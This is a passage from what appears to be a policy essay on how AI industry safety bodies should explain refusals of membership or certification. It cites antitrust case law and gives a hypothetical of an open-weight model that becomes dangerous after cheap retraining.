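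A body should also give reasons when it refuses or expels a company. The applicant could receive the full reasons and the public a shorter version without details that would help an attacker. The applicant could then fix the problem, and journalists could compare the refusal with how the body treated its founders. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the Supreme Court declined to treat an unexplained expulsion from a buyers' cooperative as automatically illegal. Under that ruling, a challenge is stronger if the group has market power or controls something companies need in order to compete. Companies probably don't need FMF membership to compete yet, but they could need a SAFA certificate if large customers insisted on one.

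These measures won't settle every case. Suppose an open-weight model passes every test but gives useful help with a pathogen after someone spends $500 retraining it. Even if its developer is careful, small and willing to pay for audits, and the body's founders might profit from keeping that developer out, a body that cared about safety would have to refuse to certify the model. It could keep sending the developer warnings and let it comment on the rules, since neither would imply to customers that the model was safe.
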